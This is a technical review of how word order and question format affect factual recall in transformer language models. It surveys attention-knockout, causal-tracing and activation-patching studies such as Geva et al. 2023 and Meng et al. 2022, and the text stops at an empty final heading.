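# How word order and question format affect the way language models recall facts

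## Three ways to ask for the same fact, and the steps from prompt to answer

In factual recall, a language model completes a prompt with a fact that it learned in training and that the prompt does not contain. Researchers usually write such a fact as a triple of subject (France), relation (capital) and attribute (Paris). Many prompts can request the same triple. "France's capital is" is a subject-first prompt because the subject comes before the words that state the relation, while "The capital of France is" is a relation-first prompt. Both are cloze prompts, which are unfinished statements that the model completes with the attribute. A question-answer prompt, such as "Q: What is the capital of France? A:", asks a question and then marks the place for the answer, either with "A:" or with the markers that a chat assistant's template puts before each reply.

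A reader of English would take these as the same request, but a model might handle them by different internal paths and still give the same output. For example, it might pick out "Paris" at the word "France" in one case and at the last word of the prompt in another. This matters because researchers tend to check an explanation of recall on one template and then apply it to the model in general. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, describe close analysis of a single controlled dataset as common in the field. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested four models on eight families of fill-in-the-blank prompts and lists natural-language question answering as untested. Most sentences in the dataset re-examined in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) follow one fixed pattern of subject, relationship, object,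 so the components that seem to recall facts in it could be responding to the sentence pattern. And if someone edits or monitors a model at the position where it recalls facts in fill-in-the-blank prompts, that position may be the wrong one for questions, which is how most people address a chat assistant.

### How a model gets from tokens to a prediction

The models in this literature are mostly decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and Llama. Such a model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give the example of the runner Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (48 in the version of GPT-2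 they studied, 28 in GPT-J).

A layer never replaces a token's vector. It adds to it, and the running total at each position is the residual stream; its value at a given layer is that token's state. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions: a head computes a weight for each position that the current token may look at, then adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there. The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on one position at a time and moves nothing sideways. Many researchers treat MLP layers as a memory in which a pattern in the state triggers the addition of stored information. Leaving out some normalisation, the state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

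$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the sum of what the attention heads add and $m$ is what the MLP layer adds. After the top layer the model converts the state of the final token, the last one in the prompt, into a probability for every possible next token. So whatever the model knows about France has to reach that last position, and attention is the only channel by which it can get there.

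Most of what follows depends on the causal mask. Before a head turns its scores into weights, the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero. Each token can therefore attend only to itself and the tokens before it. This holds in every layer, so a token's state at any depth depends only on the prompt up to and including that token.

### The three-step account

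The best-known description of recall comes from Geva and colleagues, who traced how information moved through GPT-2 and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 cloze queries that it already answered correctly.

The first step is subject enrichment. The last subject token is the final piece of the subject's name, so it is the first position that has read the whole name. Over the early layers, mainly through the MLP layers, this token's state builds up many facts about the subject. In GPT-2, for example, the vocabulary words nearest to the state for "Iron Man" include "Marvel", "Avenger", "comics", "suit", "armor" and "Stark". In the second step, information about the relation moves to the final token of the prompt. The third step is attribute extraction, in which attention heads in the upper layers, working from the final token, extract the requested attribute from the subject's state.

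In that last step, attention heads select the answer from the information in the subject's state. They did this in roughly seven out of ten predictions, so the account describes the typical case. In those predictions, the answer ranked about thousandth on average among all vocabulary words in the subject's state, but first in the attention heads' output. Most of the evidence for the order of the steps comes from experiments that stop the final token from attending to chosen words.

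Geva and colleagues illustrated all this with "Beats Music is owned by", which puts the subject first. Niwa and colleagues explain it with "The capital of France is", which puts the relation first, and Agarwal opens with the same sentence. The original data contained prompts of both orders, but the causal mask affects them very differently.

### What each token can have read

The table lays out the three prompts, counting each word or mark as one token (real tokenizers differ in small ways).

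| Prompt | Words before "France" | Tokens after "France" |
|---|---|---|
| "France's capital is" | none | "'s", "capital", "is" |
| "The capital of France is" | "The capital of" | "is" |
| "Q: What is the capital of France? A:" | "Q: What is the capital of" | "?", "A", ":" |

The subject-first prompt begins with the same token as "France's currency is" and "France's anthem is", so the state of "France" is identical in all three at every layer. That state may well hold Paris, the euro and the Marseillaise together, but it can't depend on which one the prompt goes on to ask for. The step that selects Paris must therefore come at a later token. Enrichment fits this constraint, because a broad store of facts about the subject is useful when the relation hasn't appeared yet.

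This argument has two limits. First, the model could recall Paris at either "capital" or "is", since both tokens come after "France" and can attend to it. If it recalls Paris at "capital", "is" could simply copy the result, and the mask alone doesn't show which happens. Second, the argument assumes that nothing earlier in the prompt reveals the relation. Researchers often put a few completed examples before a query, and if those are "Germany's capital is Berlin" and "Japan's capital is Tokyo", the relation is in effect already available at "France". Niwa and colleagues used five examples per query and chose ones that shared neither subject nor relation with the query for this sort of reason.

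With the relation-first prompt, the model has already read "The capital of" when it reaches "France", so the state of "France" can differ from what it would be after "The currency of". The model could extract "Paris" at that token, leaving little more than copying for the final token. It could also build the same broad store of information as before and extract the capital afterwards, as in the 2023 account.

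There is some evidence that words placed before a subject can shape the model's state at the subject in a way that affects the answer. Niwa and colleagues studied facts that change over time in four models, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They ran the same query with two different years, then copied the state of the last subject token from one run into the other. The model's preference shifted towards the answer for the copied year, while its preference for the answers for other years stayed about the same. However, these prompts placed a year before the subject, not a relation. The relation still came after the subject, and the final token also took information directly from the year.

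An earlier test changed the position of the relation itself. In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), the main template was "Given" plus the subject, followed by "the" relation "of this one is". For comparison the researchers tried templates such as "Tell me that the" relation "of" the subject "is". The relation still began to influence the final token before the subject did, but the gap between them shrank, and the text describes the stages as less obvious than before. (The caption beneath the same curves calls them obvious, so this is weak evidence in either direction.)

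The question-answer prompt resembles the relation-first cloze up to the word "France". At that token, the model can already attend to the whole relation and to the signs that the text is a question. Three more tokens follow, and a chat template would add several more. Each can attend to everything before it, so the model could combine subject and relation at any of them. The final token is a colon, which carries no information about capitals, so everything it contributes to the answer must have arrived through attention.

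The next token after a question-answer prompt also may not be the attribute. A model may begin its reply with "The capital of France is", which is a relation-first cloze prompt, and then recall the fact from that. Experiments that measure only the token right after "A:" miss such replies.

### Order and format vary separately

Comparing "France's capital is" with "Q: What is the capital of France? A:" can't show whether word order or format caused a difference in recall, because both change. The first prompt is an unfinished statement that gives the subject before the relation, while the second is a question that gives the relation first. English allows either order in either format.

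| | Subject before relation | Relation before subject |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | "France's capital is" | "The capital of France is" |
| Question | "Q: Which city is France's capital? A:" | "Q: What is the capital of France? A:" |

The three prompts at the start of this section fill three of the four cells. They allow a measurement of the effect of order among cloze prompts and of format among relation-first prompts. Testing whether order matters as much in questions requires the fourth cell, subject-first questions. English grammar makes this slightly harder, because "Which city is France's capital?" reveals that the answer is a city before the model reaches "France". Still, that question and "Which city is France's largest port?" are identical up to "France", so the mask argument holds for everything that "Which city" leaves open. "What is France's capital?" reveals less about the answer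 before "France".

Even a full set of four prompts does not completely isolate format, because a cloze prompt and a question also end in different tokens, and the ending can greatly affect recall. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes a model that was trained on facts written only as statements, then asked for capitals with requests that differed in their last words. Requests ending in a colon retrieved the exact answer at a rate of 0.002, while those ending in "is" did so at a rate of 0.814. Putting an unrelated 30-token passage before the request did not change which forms worked. This result covers newly taught facts in one training setup, and a model that has seen a fact in thousands of wordings is unlikely to be so sensitive to the ending. Still, an apparent effect of "question versus statement" may be due to the last two or three tokens.

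A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a task. Its faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains when they disable everything else. A faithfulness score measured in one cell of the table also may not hold for other cells.

### The order in which the model learned the fact

In this literature, "order" can also mean the order in which the parts of a fact appear in training, which is separate from the order of words in a query. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", then gave it the description and asked for the name. When the name had come first in training, accuracy was 0.0%, and the model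 gave the right name no more probability than a random one. When the description had come first, the model was right 96.7% of the time when asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description.

In that experiment, the model responded well to questions and sentence fragments that were not in its training data, as long as the direction matched. The fine-tuning data included 30 paraphrases of each fact, which probably helped. The failure to reverse a fact concerns facts stored in the weights, since a model given "A is B" in its prompt can infer the reverse.

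*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training from left to right on "A is B" rewards the model for predicting B after A, but never directly for predicting A after B. Consistent with this, models trained on ordinary next-token prediction in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) again scored close to 0% in the reverse direction. Training that hid parts of the sentence and made the model fill them in did better, but only when the model sometimes had to predict the first entity. Even then, the internal states for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, which suggests that the model stores two separate entries rather than one fact it can recall in either direction.

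All four prompts in the table include France and have Paris as the answer, so none of them reverses another. The reversed query would be "Paris is the capital of", with France as the answer. The two directions are easy to confuse because "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" look like the same sentence rearranged. In training, though, a model learns to predict France from Paris with the first sentence and Paris from France with the second. This hardly matters for France, since any large corpus contains both sentences many times. It can matter a good deal for obscure facts. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. A researcher who compares prompt formats on rare facts could therefore blame the format for a failure when the model never learned the fact in the tested direction.

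### How much the wording changes the answer

Researchers knew that models answer paraphrases inconsistently before anyone traced the internal steps from prompt to answer. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 cloze patterns for 38 relations, with pairs such as "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". Depending on the model, two patterns for the same fact got the same answer only about 50% to 61% of the time, even though the researchers limited the choice to plausible answers. These were BERT-type models, which fill in a blank after reading the words on both sides of it. They have no causal mask, so the mask cannot be the whole reason wording matters.

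Newer models are steadier on average when a question is reworded, but their individual answers can still change. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. Accuracy mostly changed by less than five points. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the grades for GPT-4.1's answers (correct, incorrect or not attempted) varied within about 30% of the paraphrase sets. Yet its accuracy by majority vote differed from its accuracy on the original wording by only a tenth of a point, because gains and losses cancelled out. This may also explain why *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) seems to conflict with these results by finding that models were insensitive to rephrasing. It compared the distribution of right and wrong answers across phrasings, which can stay the same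 even when individual answers change. Neither experiment varied word order and question format separately, so the results don't show which affects recall more.

This instability complicates a filter used in the internal studies. Geva and colleagues and Niwa and colleagues both kept only queries that the model answered correctly, since a wrong answer contains no successful recall to trace. In a comparison of formats, keeping only the facts that a model gets right in all four cells would discard those for which the wording changed whether the answer was correct. The internal paths may diverge most for those facts.

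## Which words the final token reads, shown by blocking attention

To complete "The capital of France is", a model must use attention to carry information from the earlier words to "is". Researchers can test which words matter, and at which layers, by blocking attention from "is" to chosen words and measuring how much the probability of "Paris" falls. Geva and colleagues applied this method to factual recall in 2023 and called it attention knockout.

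### How a knockout works

A knockout extends the causal mask to a few positions that the current token could otherwise read. It takes effect when the head turns its scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. If $r$ is the position that reads, $c$ the position it reads from and $s$ the score, the weight in layer $\ell$ and head $j$ is

$$A^{\ell,j}_{rc} = \frac{e^{\,s^{\ell,j}_{rc}+M^{\ell,j}_{rc}}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\,s^{\ell,j}_{rc'}+M^{\ell,j}_{rc'}}}$$

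The mask $M$ is normally zero for every position up to $r$. To stop position $r$ from reading the word at position $c$, the researcher sets $M^{\ell,j}_{rc} = -\infty$ for all heads in a window of neighbouring layers. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so position $r$ gives that word zero attention weight in those layers.

The researcher first runs the prompt normally to get the probability $p$ of the correct answer. The researcher then stops the final token from attending to one group of words (the subject, say) in a window of $k$ layers and runs the prompt again to get a new probability $p'$. The effect of blocking is the relative change, $(p'-p)/p$. If the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.50 to 0.20, the loss is 60%. Sliding the window from the bottom of the model to the top shows how the loss varies with depth.

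Knocking out attention to a word also makes the final token read the other words more strongly. The attention weights must still sum to one, so the head spreads the lost weight over the remaining positions, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) notes of the same intervention.

### The 2023 results

Geva and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 2019) and GPT-J (6 billion, 2021), both small by current standards. They used 1,209 queries for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, taken from CounterFact, a collection of factual triples written as sentences to complete. They blocked attention in nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, a little under a fifth of each model.

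Blocking the final token's attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, counted as the relation, cut the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest loss in earlier layers. The final token therefore seems to take in the relation first and then the subject. In GPT-2, when the final token could attend to only one of the subject's tokens, the prediction was usually preserved if that token was the last one of the name. If it was any other, the loss was typically between 50% and 100%.

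Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 21 layers. Wider windows caused larger losses, but the same two peaks appeared at almost every width. The exception was in GPT-2, where blocking attention to the relation in a single layer made no significant difference. The final token probably collects relation information over several layers, so blocking one hardly matters.

To see what the final token gets from the subject, they found the vocabulary word closest to what the attention heads together add to the final token in each layer. If that word was the model's eventual answer, they counted an extraction event. The extraction rate, the share of queries with at least one such event in any layer, was 68.2% in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J. For the MLP layers, it was 31.3% and 41%.

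Combining this count with knockouts gives the clearest picture of where the answer comes from:

| What the final token could attend to | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Only the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Only the last subject token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Only the first token of the prompt | 0% | 0% |

In GPT-2, the last subject token and the final token together preserve about two thirds of the extraction rate. In GPT-J they preserve less than half, so other positions must matter more there than they do in the three-step account.

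Geva and colleagues measured enrichment by the attributes rate, the share of the 50 vocabulary words closest to a token's state that also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the last subject token, this rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. They then zeroed the output of ten consecutive MLP or attention layers at that token. Zeroing the early MLP layers in GPT-2 lowered the attributes rate by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. Extraction depended on this enrichment. When the attention heads received the subject's state from an early layer instead of the current one, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%.

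Later work partly qualifies this for newer models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject and then restores single states to see which ones bring the answer back. In models based on Qwen, early attention layers also mattered a good deal. When the subject was a single token, every model in the comparison relied more on the token just after it. The suggested reason is that a one-token name leaves too little room to accumulate facts. "France" is a single token in many tokenizers, so it is a slightly unusual example for a theory about last subject tokens.

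### Relation first against subject first

These figures all combine prompts with both word orders. In an appendix, Geva and colleagues split the queries by whether the subject came first or later, then repeated the knockouts on each group. This is the most direct comparison of word order in the knockout literature.

Subject information reached the final token in the same range of layers in both groups. But blocking attention to the relation hurt the prediction more when the relation came before the subject, and the effect was spread across all the layers instead of peaking early.

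They attribute this to a bias towards the first position. In GPT-like models, stopping the final token from attending to the first token of a prompt tends to hurt the prediction badly, whatever that token is. The two groups differ in whether the first token belongs to the subject or the relation. In "Beats Music is owned by", it belongs to the subject, so the final token can still attend to it when the relation is blocked. In "The headquarter of WWE is in", it is "The", which counts as part of the relation, so blocking the relation blocks it too. That alone could produce a larger and more diffuse loss, even if the model recalls the fact in the same way.

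The first-token bias is well supported. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) ran knockouts on 672 CounterFact facts, comparing several sizes of GPT-2 with Llama 3, Mistral and Mamba, an architecture that passes a running state along the text instead of using softmax attention. Nearly all the transformers depended strongly on the first token, but the Mamba models did not. Endy and colleagues link this to attention sinks, the tendency of softmax heads to put a lot of weight on the first token even when it carries nothing useful. Blocking a sink forces all that weight onto other words, which may be why it does so much harm. The zero in the last row of the table also fits this explanation, since the first token alone never gave the final token the answer.

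It is less certain whether the bias explains the difference between the two orders. As a control, Geva and colleagues repeated the main experiment but always left the first token open. The largest loss from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%, and in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the loss from blocking the relation fell from about 20% to under 5%. The two peaks remained. The control shows that blocking the first token inflates the losses. But it pooled all the queries instead of splitting them by order, so it doesn't show whether the gap between relation-first and subject-first prompts disappears when the first token stays open.

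The control also affects the two groups unequally. In a subject-first prompt, the unblocked first token is part of the subject, or all of it if the subject is one token. Some of the drop from 60% to 40% may therefore come from ordinary access to the subject. A cleaner control would put the same meaningless token before every prompt, so that neither the subject nor the relation came first.

In "The capital of France is", the model may have already combined "capital" with "France" by the time it finishes the name. If so, blocking the final token from reading "capital" should hurt less than it would in a subject-first prompt. Geva and colleagues found that it hurt more. Taken at face value, their result counts against the idea that a relation-first prompt moves recall to the subject's position. But the first-position bias also makes blocking hurt more in relation-first prompts and could easily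 hide a real decrease, which is a reason to control for it.

### Facts and phrasings that differ between the groups

Even without the bias, the split would not isolate word order, because each query has its own fact and wording. The two groups therefore contain different facts and possibly a different mix of relations. One published example asks for the headquarters of WWE, and another asks for the country containing the town of Siemiatycze. If headquarters are harder to recall than countries, or the model's predictions about them are less confident, the curves will differ for that reason. Comparing "The capital of France is" with "France's capital is" would remove this problem, but the 2023 data were not built for that comparison.

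The groups are also loosely defined. Any prompt with a word before the subject counts as relation-first, even if that word is only "The" and the relation comes later. A subject-first prompt often ends in the words of the relation ("is owned by"), so the final token can pick up much of the relation from its immediate neighbours in the lowest layers, whereas a relation-first prompt often ends in "is", several words after a relation word such as "capital". That distance might explain why the final token depends more on reading the relation directly in relation-first prompts.

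### Extraction at the subject would go unnoticed

An extraction event is defined at the final token, so the extraction rate can't show whether the model picked out the answer there or at an earlier token. If a model picked out "Paris" at "France" and a later head merely copied it to "is", the head's output would still be closest to "Paris", and the query would count as an extraction event.

The answer's low average rank in the subject's own state, about thousandth, suggests that it was usually not available there to copy. However, that average covers both word orders. If the answer ranked first in a minority of relation-first prompts and far down the list everywhere else, the average rank would still be low. The ranks also come from projecting a middle-layer state onto the vocabulary, which Geva and colleagues call only an approximation. The attributes rate can't show whether the answer was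 there either, because it counts every word related to the subject, so "Seine" counts as much as "Paris".

### Information that takes another route

A knockout blocks a direct connection, but information can still reach the final token by other routes. If the final token can't attend to "capital" in layers 20 to 28, it may already have done so in layer 10. Geva and colleagues list this leakage as a limitation and block several layers at once because of it.

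Even when the final token is blocked from attending to the question at every layer, it can still get the question's content through other tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, applied this block at every text layer. The models still produced well-formed answers, partly because the tokens between the question and the end had already copied the question's content. The paper therefore describes the measured loss as the contribution of reading the question directly, on top of what the final token gets through other tokens.

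In a relation-first prompt, the subject can pass information about the relation to the final token. "France" attends to "capital", and the final token attends to "France". Blocking the final token's attention to "capital" leaves this path intact, so testing whether the subject and relation merge early also requires blocking the subject's attention to the earlier words. Niwa and colleagues blocked a subject's attention to a year placed before it and found a loss that they would have missed by blocking only the final token's attention.

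### Knockouts on questions and chat prompts

No published study appears to repeat the order split on question-answer or chat prompts in a current model. Several later knockout studies come close, but none meets all of these conditions.

Endy and colleagues also found, in every model they tested, that blocking the final token's attention to the subject had the largest effect in the late-middle layers, but they used cloze prompts and did not separate results by word order. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) marked the relation words by hand instead of treating everything outside the subject as the relation. It found that information from both the subject and the relation reached the final token in layers 10 to 20, in English and in other languages.

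In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct instructions that put the relation before the subject, such as "List three cities from China:". Attention in the middle layers mainly brought the subject's name to the final token, and the MLP layers there raised the probability of the answers. Blocking the final token's attention to the subject reduced the MLP layers' support for the answers. This differs from the 2023 account, in which attention usually delivers the answer itself, although attention also helped deliver the answers for cities.

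The instruction format isn't necessarily the cause, because the models were also newer, the task asked for three answers instead of one, and each model had a single template per dataset. Yan and Jia say that other templates need testing. The methods also differed, since Yan and Jia measured how strongly each component raised the answers' scores, while Geva and colleagues counted only cases where the answer came top. MLPs may also contribute in GPT-2 and GPT-J, given extraction rates of 31.3% and 41%.

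*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the study with the widest set of questions, measured how blocking attention affects a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states to tell whether an answer already given was false. It used four question-answering datasets and 12 base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models. For questions like "What is the capital of South Carolina?", Luo, Peng and colleagues blocked all later positions from attending to the key words, here "capital" and "South Carolina", so intermediate tokens couldn't relay information from those words to the final token either. This changed the probe's output a lot for some answers and hardly at all for others, while blocking random words of the question had a negligible effect. The results are useful for detecting false answers but don't show where the model found the answer, and blocking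 the subject and relation together would hide any difference between them.

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reorders the parts of prompts given to instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and blocks attention between those parts. But its prompts are multiple-choice questions with a passage of context, so the models can read the answer instead of recalling it.

One practical obstacle to the missing experiment is that a knockout needs a single next token whose probability can fall, and the reply to a question may not begin with the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that this happens frequently with base models given no examples, and addresses it by putting three fixed worked examples before every question. Yan and Jia's input could end in "1.", after which the first answer follows directly. Worked examples would also help with the first-position problem, because the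 prompt would begin with an example instead of the subject or relation of the actual question. The examples would have to avoid the tested relation.

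## When the relation and the subject take control of the final token

Blocking attention shows which words the final token depends on, but not how much information it has received from them by a given layer. Activation patching comes closer to measuring that. The researcher saves an internal state from a run on one prompt, substitutes it for the matching state in a run on another, and checks whether the output changes. For example, the state of "is" from "The capital of Japan is" can replace the matching state in a run on "The capital of France is". If the model then answers "Tokyo", the substituted state already held enough information to determine the answer, and if it still answers "Paris", the state did not.

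Activation patching finds only the parts of a model that respond to the difference between two prompts. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark. Patching between prompts that ask for the Colosseum's city and its country finds the parts that determine which attribute the model recalls. Each result holds only for the kind of prompt tested.

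Copying a state from a run that gets the answer right into one that gets it wrong tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the intact state is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If either of two attention heads can supply the answer, breaking one does no harm, but when both are broken, restoring either one repairs the output.

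### Causal tracing and its two sites

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used an older form of patching called causal tracing, which needs only one prompt. The model first runs normally on, say, "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher saves every state. In a second run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, which usually destroys the answer. The third run has the same noise, but the researcher restores one saved state, at token $i$ and layer $\ell$, and lets the rest of the computation continue. If $o$ is the correct answer, the indirect effect of that state is

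$$\mathrm{IE}(i,\ell) = P_{\text{restored}}[o] - P_{\text{noised}}[o]$$

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of which states can bring the answer back.

On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise cut the average probability of the answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoration worked best at two sites. The late site was the final token in the upper layers. This was expected, since the model predicts from that token, and restoring its state there brings back everything it had gathered in the normal run. The early site was the last subject token in the middle layers, where restoring a single state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average.

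Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the early site, the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. At the final token, attention mattered more. They concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject while processing its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the final token. They then edited facts by changing the weights of those MLP layers. In some names, the decisive token came before the last one, such as "Windows" in "Windows Media Player".

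The facts came from CounterFact, and the published averages don't separate its two word orders.

### The early site in newer models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* repeated the tracing on 17 GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, using 100 CounterFact sentences that the model being traced completed correctly. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, the early MLP layers again had large effects at the last subject token. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek-R1 model built on it, the early attention layers also had large effects. A DeepSeek model built on Llama showed no clear effect of attention at that token, so the pattern seems to depend on the base model.

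Two follow-up tests on the Qwen models gave conflicting results about the importance of attention. The first, severing, holds a layer's output at its noised value after the clean state is restored, to measure how much of the recovery depended on that layer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, severing attention where its effect was most concentrated removed about 8% of the recovery, while severing MLP layers chosen the same way removed about 84%. In the second test, the researchers set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero at the last subject token, and blocking early attention this way did a lot of damage. They trust the second test more because information can flow around a severed attention layer. They also checked the size of the MLP layers, the number and type of attention heads, and the vocabulary as possible causes, but none matched the pattern.

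Early attention at the last subject token had also turned up in GPT-J. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) interprets it as the model recognising the subject's name and joining its tokens, and its severing test suggested that attention does little to recall the facts themselves. That can't fully explain the pattern in Qwen, which persisted when every subject was a single token and there was nothing to join. But *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models, including Qwen, and found the early site mainly in the MLP layers of all four, with attention as a secondary contributor in Qwen. The position of the early site is therefore fairly consistent across models, but the studies differ on which component is mainly responsible for it.

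The exception in the 2025 comparison is that when the subject is a single token, the effect rises at the token after it. In "France's capital is", that token is "'s", which the final token can read later. In "The capital of France is", it is "is", the final token itself. The same rise would therefore mean that information passes through an intermediate token in the first prompt but goes straight to the final token in the second. The comparison did not separate the two word orders, so its averages may include both cases.

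### Where an effect can appear depends on what the researcher corrupts

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, on 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of patching the MLP layers at the last subject token had a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped subjects the peak hardly stood out, and across settings the noise peak was two to five times higher. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that don't occur with ordinary text, though they don't call the earlier results illusory. Swapping also preserves what the two subjects share, such as being a landmark in a city, so patching can't locate that shared information.

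The choice of which words to corrupt has a stronger influence, and it follows directly from the causal mask. A token that comes before the first corrupted word has the same states in the normal run and the noised run. Restoring them replaces a vector with an identical one, so their indirect effect is exactly zero, whatever the model does at that token. This leaves the following positions where a trace can find anything:

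| Prompt | Noise on the subject | Noise on the relation words |
|---|---|---|
| "France's capital is" | "France", "'s", "capital", "is" | "'s", "capital", "is" |
| "The capital of France is" | "France", "is" | "The", "capital", "of", "France", "is" |

A relation-first prompt can show no effect at "capital" when the noise is on the subject, even if the model depends heavily on that word. Likewise, a subject-first prompt can show no effect at "France" when the noise is on the relation. Meng and colleagues partly checked for this kind of problem by also corrupting the token after the subject. The effects shrank somewhat but stayed at the last subject token, so the early site isn't simply the last corrupted position.

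Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, moved the noise to the relation. On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the effect, averaged over layers, was 2.23% at the last relation token and at most 0.06% at any other token. In GPT-J, it was 3.15% and at most 0.06%. The last relation token also had the largest effect in Llama-2, but the effect was far weaker, at 0.06% against at most 0.02% elsewhere. They concluded that the model works out the relation at the last relation token, from the early layers through the middle-late ones.

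However, they counted all the words after the subject as relation words. The last relation token is "is" in "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is" and "of" in the subject-first prompt "Marco Reus is a citizen of". Both are the final token of the prompt, so the site they report is in the same place as the late site of 2022, and a large effect is expected there whichever words the researcher corrupts. In a subject-first prompt that ends with the relation, no trace can separate understanding the relation from preparing the prediction, because both happen at the same token.

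Relation-first prompts do separate them, and there the effect at the words before the subject averaged only 0.03% in GPT-2 XL. The effect at the last subject token averaged 0.04%. This is weak evidence against the idea that the model picks out the answer at the subject when it has already read the relation, because the average includes subject-first prompts, for which the effect at the subject has to be zero.

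Liu and colleagues also projected the final token's state onto the vocabulary. After "Evan Dimas Darmono is a native speaker of", the closest words at layer 35 of GPT-2 XL included "English", "languages", "Arabic" and "Italian". Over all prompts, the share of the closest words that fitted the relation rose until about layer 36 of 48. The final token's state seems to be close to several words of the right type before it favors one answer, which suggests that the relation shapes the state before the subject determines the answer.

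### Relation before answer in four models

Agarwal tested that timing in Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2 by patching between ordinary prompts, without noise. At every other layer, Agarwal replaced the final token's state in one prompt (the receiver) with the one from another prompt (the donor) and recorded whether the model's answer switched.

The test for when the relation takes control uses two prompts with the same subject. The receiver prompt is about the capital of France and the donor prompt is about France's official language, so the patch succeeds if the model answers "French". The test for when the subject takes control uses two prompts with the same relation. Here the donor prompt is about the capital of Japan, and the patch succeeds if the model answers "Tokyo". The onset is the first tested layer at which the success rate passes 0.4 and stays above it at the next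 tested layer.

| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Subject onset | Gap (share of depth) | Gap at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 (43%) | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 (31%) | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 (44%) | 10 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 (31%) | 6 |

The relation came before the subject in every model at every threshold from 0.2 to 0.5, but the size of the gap is less certain. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 moved the relation onset in Llama-3.2-3B from layer 6 to layer 14, while the subject onset didn't move in any model. The relation's influence apparently builds up over many layers, and the subject's arrives within a few. The two onsets also come from partly different prompts, because Agarwal averaged the relation results over six pairs of relations and the subject results over all eight prompt families.

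Agarwal also steered the models by adding vectors to their states. A relation vector was the average difference between states for prompts with the same subject and different relations. In the middle layers, relation vectors produced the intended answer in 62% to 77% of cases, and subject vectors in 1% to 25%. In the late layers, subject vectors worked in 43% to 95% of cases, but relation vectors still worked in 41% to 76%. The relation can therefore still steer the answer late in the model, even though it no longer prevails in a direct conflict with the subject.

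### One patch at two depths

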